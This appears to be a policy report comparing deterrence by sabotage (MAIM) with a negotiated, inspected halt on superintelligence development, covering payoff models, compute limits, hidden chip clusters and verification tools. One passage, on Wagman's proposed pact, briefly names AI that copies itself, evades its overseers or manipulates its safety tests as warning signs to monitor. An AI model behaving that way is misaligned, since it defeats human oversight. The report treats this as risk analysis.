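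The same dilemma applies to MAIM. According to *Against racing to AGI*, MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. Delaney therefore suggests that MAIM's supporters try to make China more aware of the dangers of racing. But a government frightened enough to hold back may also be frightened enough to strike. It can threaten and wait if it thinks its rival will then stop, but if it thinks the rival will continue regardless, waiting only gives the rival more time.

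The RAND researchers propose making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which is nearly the opposite of the MAIM proposal to leave them vulnerable. Strong protection would probably reduce the temptation to attack once it was in place. But the period before it was finished could be the most dangerous, because rivals might think they had to act soon or lose the chance.

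### Who would be the aggressor?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercer, and other states can fairly regard its superintelligence project as an act of war. They note that Russia wouldn't feel safe just because the United States promised to use a superintelligence peacefully.

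This argument is strong if a government is openly building a superintelligence to subdue its rivals, but less convincing if a private company says it is developing medicines and better software, since one project could serve all of these purposes. An attacker would have to persuade other countries that it had stopped a bid for dominance rather than destroyed a business. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as national security experts learn more about it.

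Peace depends more on what each side believes than on which side is right. If the attacker thinks it acted in self-defence and the victim sees an unprovoked attack, both will feel justified in escalating. Delaney thinks most Americans would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, which is a reason to expect Washington to negotiate. But giving in could look weak, so American leaders might find it easier to slow down if they could say they were doing so because of their own safety concerns, or if China agreed to limit its AI development too.

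Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. This is part of a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which also includes better intelligence about rivals, enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind, and protection of society as well as data centres. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A state could also break such a promise when it felt most threatened, so his strategy relies much more on protection.

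### Do the dangers come from MAIM or from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many criticisms of MAIM are really criticisms of the race to superintelligence. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, governments would misread one another's projects, and a sudden breakthrough could frighten them into an early attack. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM at least gives states a way to warn one another before it comes to war.

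Others had made the first part of this argument independently. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assumed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and concluded that a race would make war between great powers more likely. Frelinger and Mueller, who favour resilience over sabotage, also see an all-out race as a serious security risk for the United States.

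So Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the underlying fear. If leaders are already thinking about attacking one another's data centres, an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and data centres far from cities would probably help. It would be unfair to compare MAIM with a peaceful world that wasn't available. *Against racing to AGI* similarly compares deterrence with an uncontrolled race, and leaves open which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

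The reply works less well for dangers that MAIM would add. A government that has publicly threatened to attack may feel obliged to do so, even when the evidence is poor, because backing down would weaken its later threats. Each side would also have to accept that its own projects were exposed and prepare its own attacks, which its rival might see as a sign that war was coming. States might do some of this anyway, but a doctrine that encouraged it would make it more common.

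The reply also assumes that governments would be this afraid even without MAIM, but Mazarr sees little evidence of such fear so far. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If they are right, threatening attacks would add a risk of war to a rivalry that might otherwise stay mostly commercial. If superintelligence instead looks likely to arrive suddenly, governments will be afraid whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja's case becomes much stronger.

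Either way, deterrence would get harder to maintain over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips would continue to make AI more capable, until developers no longer needed huge data centres to go beyond today's frontier. States would then have to threaten smaller projects that were harder to find and looked more and more like ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only until states can move to something more stable, so they could accept some of this decline. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the chips and large computing clusters that developers need to build such systems.

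## Would a negotiated halt hold better than mutual threats?

Threats of sabotage can fail because a rival's progress is hard to see, the threat isn't credible, or superintelligence is too tempting. A treaty would face the same pressures, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect one to withstand them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they consider a moratorium on AI development that would begin either immediately or once tests revealed dangerous abilities. They note that militaries want exactly those abilities, and that a treaty nobody could verify would be "toothless" because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Without a threat of force, they argue, some states would break the treaty and attempt an intelligence recursion.

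The history of unverified treaties supports them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Scher and colleagues have the same worry about AI. They reject voluntary chip declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The objection therefore applies to a voluntary pause but mostly not to a treaty like the one proposed, which has inspectors and permits force as a last resort. Hostile powers have accepted inspectors before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

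Part of the objection still applies. Armed forces would still want better AI, the tools for checking what chips are doing are immature, and a treaty that allows an attack on a nuclear-armed cheater doesn't make the threat of one more credible. But the treaty does define the offence more clearly, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run is precise, whereas nobody can say exactly when an intelligence recursion begins.

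### A secret state project

A government that wanted to cheat could hide a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job uses about half of that. Sixteen of them therefore manage 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 chips it takes just over two days. (Scher and colleagues' own figure for 16 chips is two years, because they assume less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.)

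The table extends this to other cluster sizes and to a run of about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The last column is Scher and colleagues' judgement.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-5's training | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Over 250 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 8 months | 40 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 4 years | Unclear |
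| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 5 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 15 days | Yes |

A cheater could break the limit with a cluster that is hard to find, but with 2025 methods it couldn't make much progress that way. To match even GPT-5 within a year, it would need several thousand chips, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site not much bigger than that.

A cheater could scatter its chips, dividing 10,000 H100s into 625 groups of 16, each small enough to stay outside the inspection system. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to avoid inspection. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites, because such a network is of little use until somebody learns to train on it efficiently. The chips may not be hard to get. If smugglers have taken 100,000 H100s into China, the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate, a secret project of this size would need only a tenth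 of them.

Military data centres are another weak spot. The draft would let governments give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks. Armed forces would probably insist on this, but it would weaken inspection where a rival would most expect to find a secret project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities probably don't exist yet, though governments may build them as they recognise the stakes.

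A false report of a rival's secret project could also frighten a government into abandoning a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

### Leaving openly

A halt would fail fastest if a state openly withdrew. A government with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could expel the inspectors in the morning and pass 10²⁴ FLOP by the evening. A state that has decided to race may ignore the draft's rules about giving notice and surrendering chips.

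A withdrawing state's rivals would know at once, however, and they would already know where its chips were. Scher and colleagues list this as a benefit of gathering chips in declared sites, which are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The rivals would have weeks or months before the state got well past the old frontier. That is much more warning than they could expect under MAIM, in which a company might begin a recursion by giving its existing AI agents a different task.

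They might not use the time well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, was also meant to last indefinitely. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violating the treaty, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The treaty had lasted more than thirty years, but inspections and complaints could not keep it in force once one side accused the other of cheating.

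Governments could make a halt harder to leave by changing the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. They leave both out of the main draft. Licences would be especially useful because a state that withdrew would lose the use of its chips without anyone bombing them, but engineers would first have to build locks that a determined government couldn't break.

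### A state that never joins

A halt would achieve little if either the United States or China refused to join. Any other holdout would find it harder to build superintelligence. Members of the agreement could stop it from buying AI chips or renting them over the internet, and building its own chip industry would take many years. The holdout would be more dangerous if it already had a large stock of chips, or if it was a nuclear power such as Russia that others wouldn't dare to attack.

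The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and most experts credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four exceptions in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but it would mean four failures for a halt on superintelligence if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligence built anywhere is as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

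*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government that understood the danger would build a superintelligence. It says that people who expect holdouts are imagining a technology with a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The website puts the odds of disaster far higher and calls the race suicidal. If some leader still disagreed, it says, a coalition including the United States, China and Russia could make clear that it would use force. The page adds that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

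North Korea's leaders avoid their own destruction, but they also broke the rules to get a weapon they thought would make them safer. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have the same motive. The website's argument works only if leaders come to believe that nobody could control one. Many experts take the danger seriously, but estimates of around 10% are common. A risk of that size is closer to the gamble the website dismisses than to certain suicide.

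### Better algorithms

The fourth failure could happen even if no one cheats on chips. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, so a cluster has to be three times smaller each year to remain equally safe, and 27 times smaller after three years. A project that once needed 10,000 H100s would then need about 370, and the draft's 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to less than one chip. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those even if they could.

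The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Other estimates differ enough to imply very different lifetimes for a halt.

| Yearly improvement | Source | What could replace 10,000 H100s after three years |
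|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | About 2,400 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, from Epoch AI | About 370 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's more recent "possibly" | 10 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | Less than one chip |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and model size fixed, so the 1.6 leaves out gains from better data, which would help a cheater just as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the minimum training compute needed for a given score on a common index has fallen. This includes gains by developers who catch up by training on a stronger model's answers. One reader of the MIRI piece on the forum LessWrong thought 60 was too high but 3 too low. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also favours a several-fold figure, possibly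 ten or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

During a halt the rate should fall, even without a research ban, because nobody would be releasing stronger models for others to copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that most of the measured progress came from one change, the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that change grows with compute. If future improvements follow the same pattern, they will help a cheater with a small hidden cluster less than the averages suggest.

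The compute needed for a given level of performance can also drop suddenly. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady improvement gives officials time to lower the limits, but they may get little warning of another advance like the transformer. They also don't know how much more efficient AI could become. People learn from far less data than current models need, so much more efficient methods are probably possible, and those methods might look nothing like today's AI.

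For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as chips. How long the halt lasts depends largely on how well the research ban works. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from 3-fold to 1.2-fold, a 27-fold gain would take eighteen years instead of three. If researchers widely ignored the ban, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters until the task became hopeless.

### Would the draft still be enough?

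In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", although progress in AI could weaken it. AI progress in the thirteen months since then has weakened it a good deal.

The draft mostly restricts training, which made sense while models could do little AI research on their own. Today's models are still poor at inventing new methods, so a halt now would probably come before a full intelligence recursion. But a huge number of AI agents that can already do a research project's engineering without help would still be running in data centres around the world. Inspectors would need to check what people were asking these agents to do, and Scher and colleagues warned that such checks might become impossible.

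Downloadable models are a harder problem because a secret project could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, instead of training its own model. With 100 hidden H100s, the project would exceed the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for modifying older models in 23 days. With 16, it would take about five months. Nobody knows whether further training on that scale could produce anything close to superintelligence, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better starting point than a cheater would have had in 2025.

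*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how even a state with few chips could break out very quickly once AI can automate AI research. Governments might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying that a government had deleted every copy of a secret model would be difficult, and it would be hopeless for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

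So the claim of November 2025 no longer holds as written. The draft would still stop the largest training runs, which need data centres that inspectors could find, and this might delay superintelligence by years. To make superintelligence unlikely for decades, negotiators would now have to lower the compute limits and add checks on how people use existing models. The same progress weakens deterrence by sabotage, since bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the copies of a model on other people's computers.

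### How a treaty changes the temptation to race

In the previous section's example, winning was worth 100, holding back was worth 30 and the punishment was 50, so a state held back only if its chance of being stopped was above 0.47. A treaty could make holding back more attractive, because the state would no longer expect its rival to race, and members could keep buying chips. If this raised the value of holding back to 50, the chance of being stopped would only have to be above 0.33, or (100 − 50) / (100 + 50).

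This matters for secret projects because inspectors get more chances to find a slow one. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of catching a hidden project and shutting it down. Over two years the chance is 36%, which is enough to deter this state under the treaty. Without the treaty's benefits, deterring it would take three years (49%). A limit on chips therefore both slows the cheater down and gives inspectors more time to find the project.

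The treaty helps much less if the prize is enormous. If winning is worth 1,000, raising the value of holding back from 30 to 50 lowers the required chance only from 92% to 90%. A government that believed the prize was that large would be almost as hard to hold to a treaty as to deter with threats.

Leaders' beliefs about loss of control can matter more than either inspections or threats. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and leaders count human extinction as a loss of 1,000. If holding back is worth 30, they will race when nobody can catch them unless they put the risk of extinction above about 6.4%. If a treaty raises the value of holding back to 50, that threshold falls to about 4.5%. At the 5% risk in the website's example, these leaders would race without a treaty and hold back with one. The numbers are invented, but they show how a treaty can persuade a government to hold back even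 if it isn't convinced disaster is certain.

### When shared danger makes cooperation possible

These calculations cover one state's choice and take its rival's behaviour as given. Root models the American and Chinese choices together, starting with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. The players in Root's model therefore end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

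"Wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, preemptive strikes, and repeated play all make the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. One likely reason is that a large enough breakthrough leaves the loser with no next round in which to retaliate.

The shared dangers are the only feature Root adds that could make cooperation possible. In the earlier model from RAND, the two governments could also cooperate if they decided that the risks of speeding up outweighed the advantage of being first.

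A simpler game with invented numbers shows why. If both states hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 80 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 30. Suppose every project also carries a danger that reduces both states' payoffs by the same amount on average.

| Shared loss from each project | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold back 60, race 80 | Hold back 0, race 30 | Both race |
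| 25 | Hold back 60, race 55 | Hold back −25, race −20 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 35 | Hold back 60, race 45 | Hold back −35, race −40 | Both hold back |

If the two states share no danger, a treaty always goes against their interests. If the danger is very large, they hardly need one. A treaty is most useful in the middle row, where neither state wants to race as long as it is confident that the other isn't racing. Inspections can provide that confidence better than threats of sabotage can, because a state that prepares to attack its rival's data centres gives the rival a reason to distrust it.

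Whether the middle row describes the real world depends on what the two governments believe. If they see superintelligence mainly as a weapon, the top row and Root's first result apply instead.

### How MIRI's researchers rate the two strategies

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared the two strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rated the risks of four possible futures, including a US government project to win the race and a "light-touch" world much like today's.

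| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. The ratings also describe each strategy once it is in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but the risk columns don't account for it. A government choosing a strategy has to consider that talks could last for years while the race continues, which would leave it in one of the riskier rows.

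The low rating for war is the most doubtful. It seems right for a halt that members accept, but a halt that someone breaks could end in air strikes, as the draft allows. Barnett and Scher's medium rating for loss of control under threats of sabotage is easier to defend. They note that even if the United States and China stopped fearing domination by each other, the two countries could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and threats meant to prevent domination might not stop them.

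### How each strategy would fail

The two strategies differ most in what happens when something goes wrong. The times below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Strategy | What goes wrong | How fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A member runs a secret project | Months to years | Possibly none |
| Halt | A major power walks out | Hours to break the limit, months to pass the frontier | Immediate |
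| Halt | A state that never joined catches up | Years | Long |
| Halt | Better algorithms make the limits obsolete | Years, or suddenly after a breakthrough | Good if gradual, little if sudden |
| Threats | A rival starts a recursion unnoticed | Weeks to years | Little |
| Threats | Sabotage delays a project but doesn't stop it | Months | The attacker finds out when work resumes |
| Threats | A state attacks by mistake, or its victim hits back harder | Hours to days | Little |
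| Threats | Projects become too hard to sabotage | Years | Long, but it tempts rivals to attack early |

Everyone starts further from superintelligence under a halt than under MAIM. A cheater has to find chips, hide them and make up for lost research before it gets ahead, all of which takes time. Under MAIM, companies are free to work until just before a recursion starts, so the last step can be short. Barnett and Scher stress that rivals relying on sabotage must always be able to notice and stop a project before it reaches a decisive lead.

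Mistakes also do less harm under a halt. If inspectors wrongly suspect a data centre, they visit it and find that it is running a chatbot for customers. A state that relies on sabotage may have to decide, without seeing inside, whether to attack the same building. Mazarr adds that threats give a racing state a reason to hurry, since it wants to finish before its rivals strike. Inspections put some of the same pressure on a secret project, but not on the many open projects that comply.

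Each act of sabotage makes the next one harder, and Barnett and Scher suggest that the attacker may eventually run out of methods. A halt also weakens over time as algorithms improve, but its members can respond by lowering the limits, and researchers can use the extra years to work on safety.

A halt is likely to hold better than mutual threats against most failures, with the main exception being a well-hidden state project. Under MAIM, governments expect their rivals to be working on advanced AI and keep their own programmes going, so a secret breakthrough might put them only months behind. Under a halt, the honest members would have stopped, so a cheater that went unnoticed for several years could have no competitors. The halt's advantage therefore depends on catching secret projects while they are still far from superintelligence.

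## Which strategy needs less trust between rivals?

A government that says it doesn't trust a rival may mean any of three things. It may expect the rival to do harm whenever it gets the chance. It may doubt its own information about what the rival is doing. Or it may fear that the rival will use whatever it learns through spying or inspections to steal a model or plan an attack.

The United States and China have little goodwill toward each other, but neither strategy depends much on it. A state can deter an enemy, and treaties include inspections because governments expect one another to cheat. The strategies differ more in what each side must know about its rival and what it must reveal about itself.

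### What each side must believe for deterrence to work

Rivals can begin deterrence by sabotage without signing an agreement or even meeting. But each side has to see its rival's progress, interpret it correctly, and expect the rival to leave it alone if it holds back.

Under MAIM, a state that leaves its data centres exposed gives its rival the means to attack at any time and for any reason. The state has to believe that its rival will attack only if the state crosses the red line, which comes close to relying on the rival's goodwill. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that promises to reward good behaviour can lack credibility, just as threats can, because benign intentions may change.

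A rival could also attack by mistake, and the fear of this weakens the deterrent because holding back no longer guarantees safety. In the earlier example, winning was worth 100, holding back was worth 30 and the punishment was a loss of 50, so a state held back if it put its chance of being stopped above 47%. Suppose it also sees a 30% chance that its rival will wrongly attack it when it holds back, with the same loss of 50. Holding back is then worth only 6 on average (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50), and the state is deterred only if it puts its chance of being stopped above 63%.

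### Can spies see a superintelligence project coming?

In an AI Frontiers article on MAIM's "observability problem", Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can reliably see each other's progress in AI. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data might matter as much, and neither can be photographed. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, and its developers credited better algorithms for much of its low cost.

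Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for an intelligence agency to follow. The agency would also have to watch at least a dozen American labs that are developing frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who can judge how close a lab is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the secrets of building it, so the victim can't tell monitoring from theft. A state might also spread false information to make its AI look worse than it is.

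Arnold thinks China can infiltrate American labs more easily than the US can infiltrate Chinese ones. American labs have poor security, while Chinese labs have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. This helps MAIM a little, because the project that most needs deterring is probably American.

States can misinterpret what they see a rival doing. Arnold imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and activate their sabotage plans, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late.

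Even good spies raise many false alarms when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that any given lab has begun an intelligence recursion, and that spies correctly flag 80% of the labs that have begun one and wrongly flag 10% of those that haven't. Out of every 1,000 labs, they would flag 40 guilty ones and 95 innocent ones, so an alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. If the government could then send inspectors who recognised 90% of the guilty labs and wrongly condemned 5% of the innocent ones, it would be left with 36 guilty labs and about 5 innocent ones, and would be right almost 90% of the time. A government relying on spies alone should therefore hesitate to attack.

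Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less worried about visibility. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they assume that rivals will notice breakthroughs towards AGI because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise them. That assumption works for products but less well for models that a company uses only internally, where a recursion would probably begin.

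Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous. That is a good reason to prefer MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a halt, because a halt makes monitoring easier. Inspectors would look for large amounts of undeclared computing, whereas under MAIM spies have to judge what a huge, legal project is about to do next. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if governments tracked more signs of progress and set clear thresholds for action.

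### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks this is circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when to attack its rival. If the rival knows this, the threat is least likely to persuade it when the state most needs inspections.

A state could threaten its rival's ordinary data centres or targets outside AI until the rival lets inspectors in, but Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented. The state would also need to check the inspectors' findings carefully, since a rival that admits inspectors under threat will hide what it can.

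Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer, arguing that governments can begin with espionage and add inspections later, and that a rival that keeps refusing inspections shows hostile intent. This avoids the circular problem because outsiders can see a refusal even when they can't see the AI. A state could then threaten to respond if a rival remains secretive, rather than if it reaches a particular level of progress.

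But innocent states also refuse inspections, perhaps to protect trade secrets or military plans, or to avoid looking weak. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s although it had secretly destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. American and British leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons, and invaded in 2003.

Under a treaty, states agree beforehand where inspectors may go, so refusing them entry is a violation even if the site is harmless. That makes a refusal easier to interpret, though the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty would weaken this advantage in the cases that matter most.

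### A pact between governments that expect cheating

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for governments with little trust in each other. American and Chinese officials would each do their own checks, so neither country would have to take the word of the other or of a neutral agency.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a looser pact on the same principle. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. Wagman thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades its overseers or makes biological attacks easier. They could agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when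 the signs appear.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The pact only has to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

Wagman's pact would interfere with ordinary AI development much less than MIRI's halt, but inspectors would find some of its warning signs harder to check. They could detect a jump in computing from chip counts and electricity use, but only people with access inside the company could see how much AI research AI does on its own or whether a model tries to manipulate its safety tests. MIRI's limit on training compute is cruder, but inspectors would need less access to secrets to check it.

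Either agreement would combine several verification methods. The table gives a rough judgement of how ready each method was in December 2026 and what else a rival could learn from it.

| Method | Ready to use? | What a rival could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Largely, because few companies make them | How fast a country is adding computing |
| Searching for undeclared sites | For large sites that nobody is hiding | Little that its satellites don't already show |
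| On-site inspection | Yes, but not around the clock | A site's layout, power supply, cooling and security |
| Checking what chips compute | In pilots | Code, data or model designs, unless the tools conceal them |
| Interviews | Yes | Who the key researchers are and what they know |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Anything the informant reveals |
| National intelligence | Yes, and already in use | Anything the spies can reach |

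### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied which parts of verification would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. They think inspectors could track new chips, because only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to processors. Declared data centres also look manageable, since an operator can cut power to a whole site from one place.

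Hidden chips are the weak point. According to Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, companies have made about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner but had located only about 3 million in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Analysts find data centres from above mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

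That test shows that large sites are easy to spot when nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government tries to hide one, nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger size would be difficult. A site in that range could break the draft's training limit within days. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think others could find a site of 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

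### Looking inside a declared data centre

On-site inspection is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, with strong precedents in nuclear inspections. But it takes a lot of staff, and inspectors can't watch everything all the time. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, destructive chip tests and continuous monitoring for deception, aren't feasible yet.

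Remote video inspections would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates them as relatively established and proposes using export controls as a trial run for future treaties. The United States already wants to know where its exported chips end up, so it could learn which methods work before either country's security depended on them.

An inspector walking through a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. Rerunning a sample of the work would help, but inspectors first need a reliable record of the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. This is useful because each government would suspect a monitoring chip that the other had made. Other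 tools would have to interpret the recording, and it can't reveal undeclared chips.

Engineers have begun testing such ideas on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering company's pilot system for rerunning work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan for these defences and publishes failures as well as successes.

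The developers hope that such systems will eventually be able to prove specific claims, such as that a data centre is only running finished models or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. But checking a few racks is much easier than checking a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, especially if the owner is a government trying to cheat. Amodo is also describing its own field, and it presents the work as pilots and components, not a finished system.

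Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly find that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. These Chinese and Western researchers also consider how to develop verification tools that both countries can trust. Joint development would help because a government has little reason to believe a reassuring result from equipment that only its rival understands.

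### People who might talk

Technical checks can't reveal a project that inspectors don't know exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best at finding secret projects. Governments could start using both without developing new technology.

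One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. This might work better in the United States than in China, where Arnold thinks state surveillance already makes AI labs harder to infiltrate.

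Inspectors could interview researchers too, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. Polygraph tests would add little certainty, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them.

Human sources matter because the research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers used the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows how to find every cluster that small. The researchers are easier to track because there are few of them. Many ideas also need larger experiments to show whether they work.

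This advantage could disappear as AI takes over research. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do the work alone, the project needs only chips and a capable model, so there may be nobody left to inform on it.

A treaty can also make spying less provocative. Scher notes that arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with this equipment. Under MAIM, a state would have to tolerate its rival's spies without such an agreement. Arnold thinks it is an open question whether either side would do so.

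### Secrets and targets

Vaynman and Volpe think inspections would reveal too much for a treaty on AI to work. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and both armies and economies rely on it so widely. To tell whether a model served a forbidden military purpose, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner planned to use it. Nuclear inspections reveal less because nuclear technology is more isolated, so an inspector who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

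Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring it to run on separate hardware. This could help with future limits on weapons. It would do much less to stop superintelligence, which could be just as dangerous if a civilian company built it.

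In the same volume, James Fearon sees a similar difficulty with AI for chemical and biological research. The United States and China may both want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, but scientists would gain so much from wide access that monitoring for forbidden work would be hard.

A compute limit avoids part of this problem because it applies to both civilian and military training. Inspectors need to know how much compute a training run uses, but not what the model is for. Miles Brundage, another contributor, points out that a chip can do only so many operations per second. If its owner can account for nearly all of them, little "dark compute" is left for a secret project.

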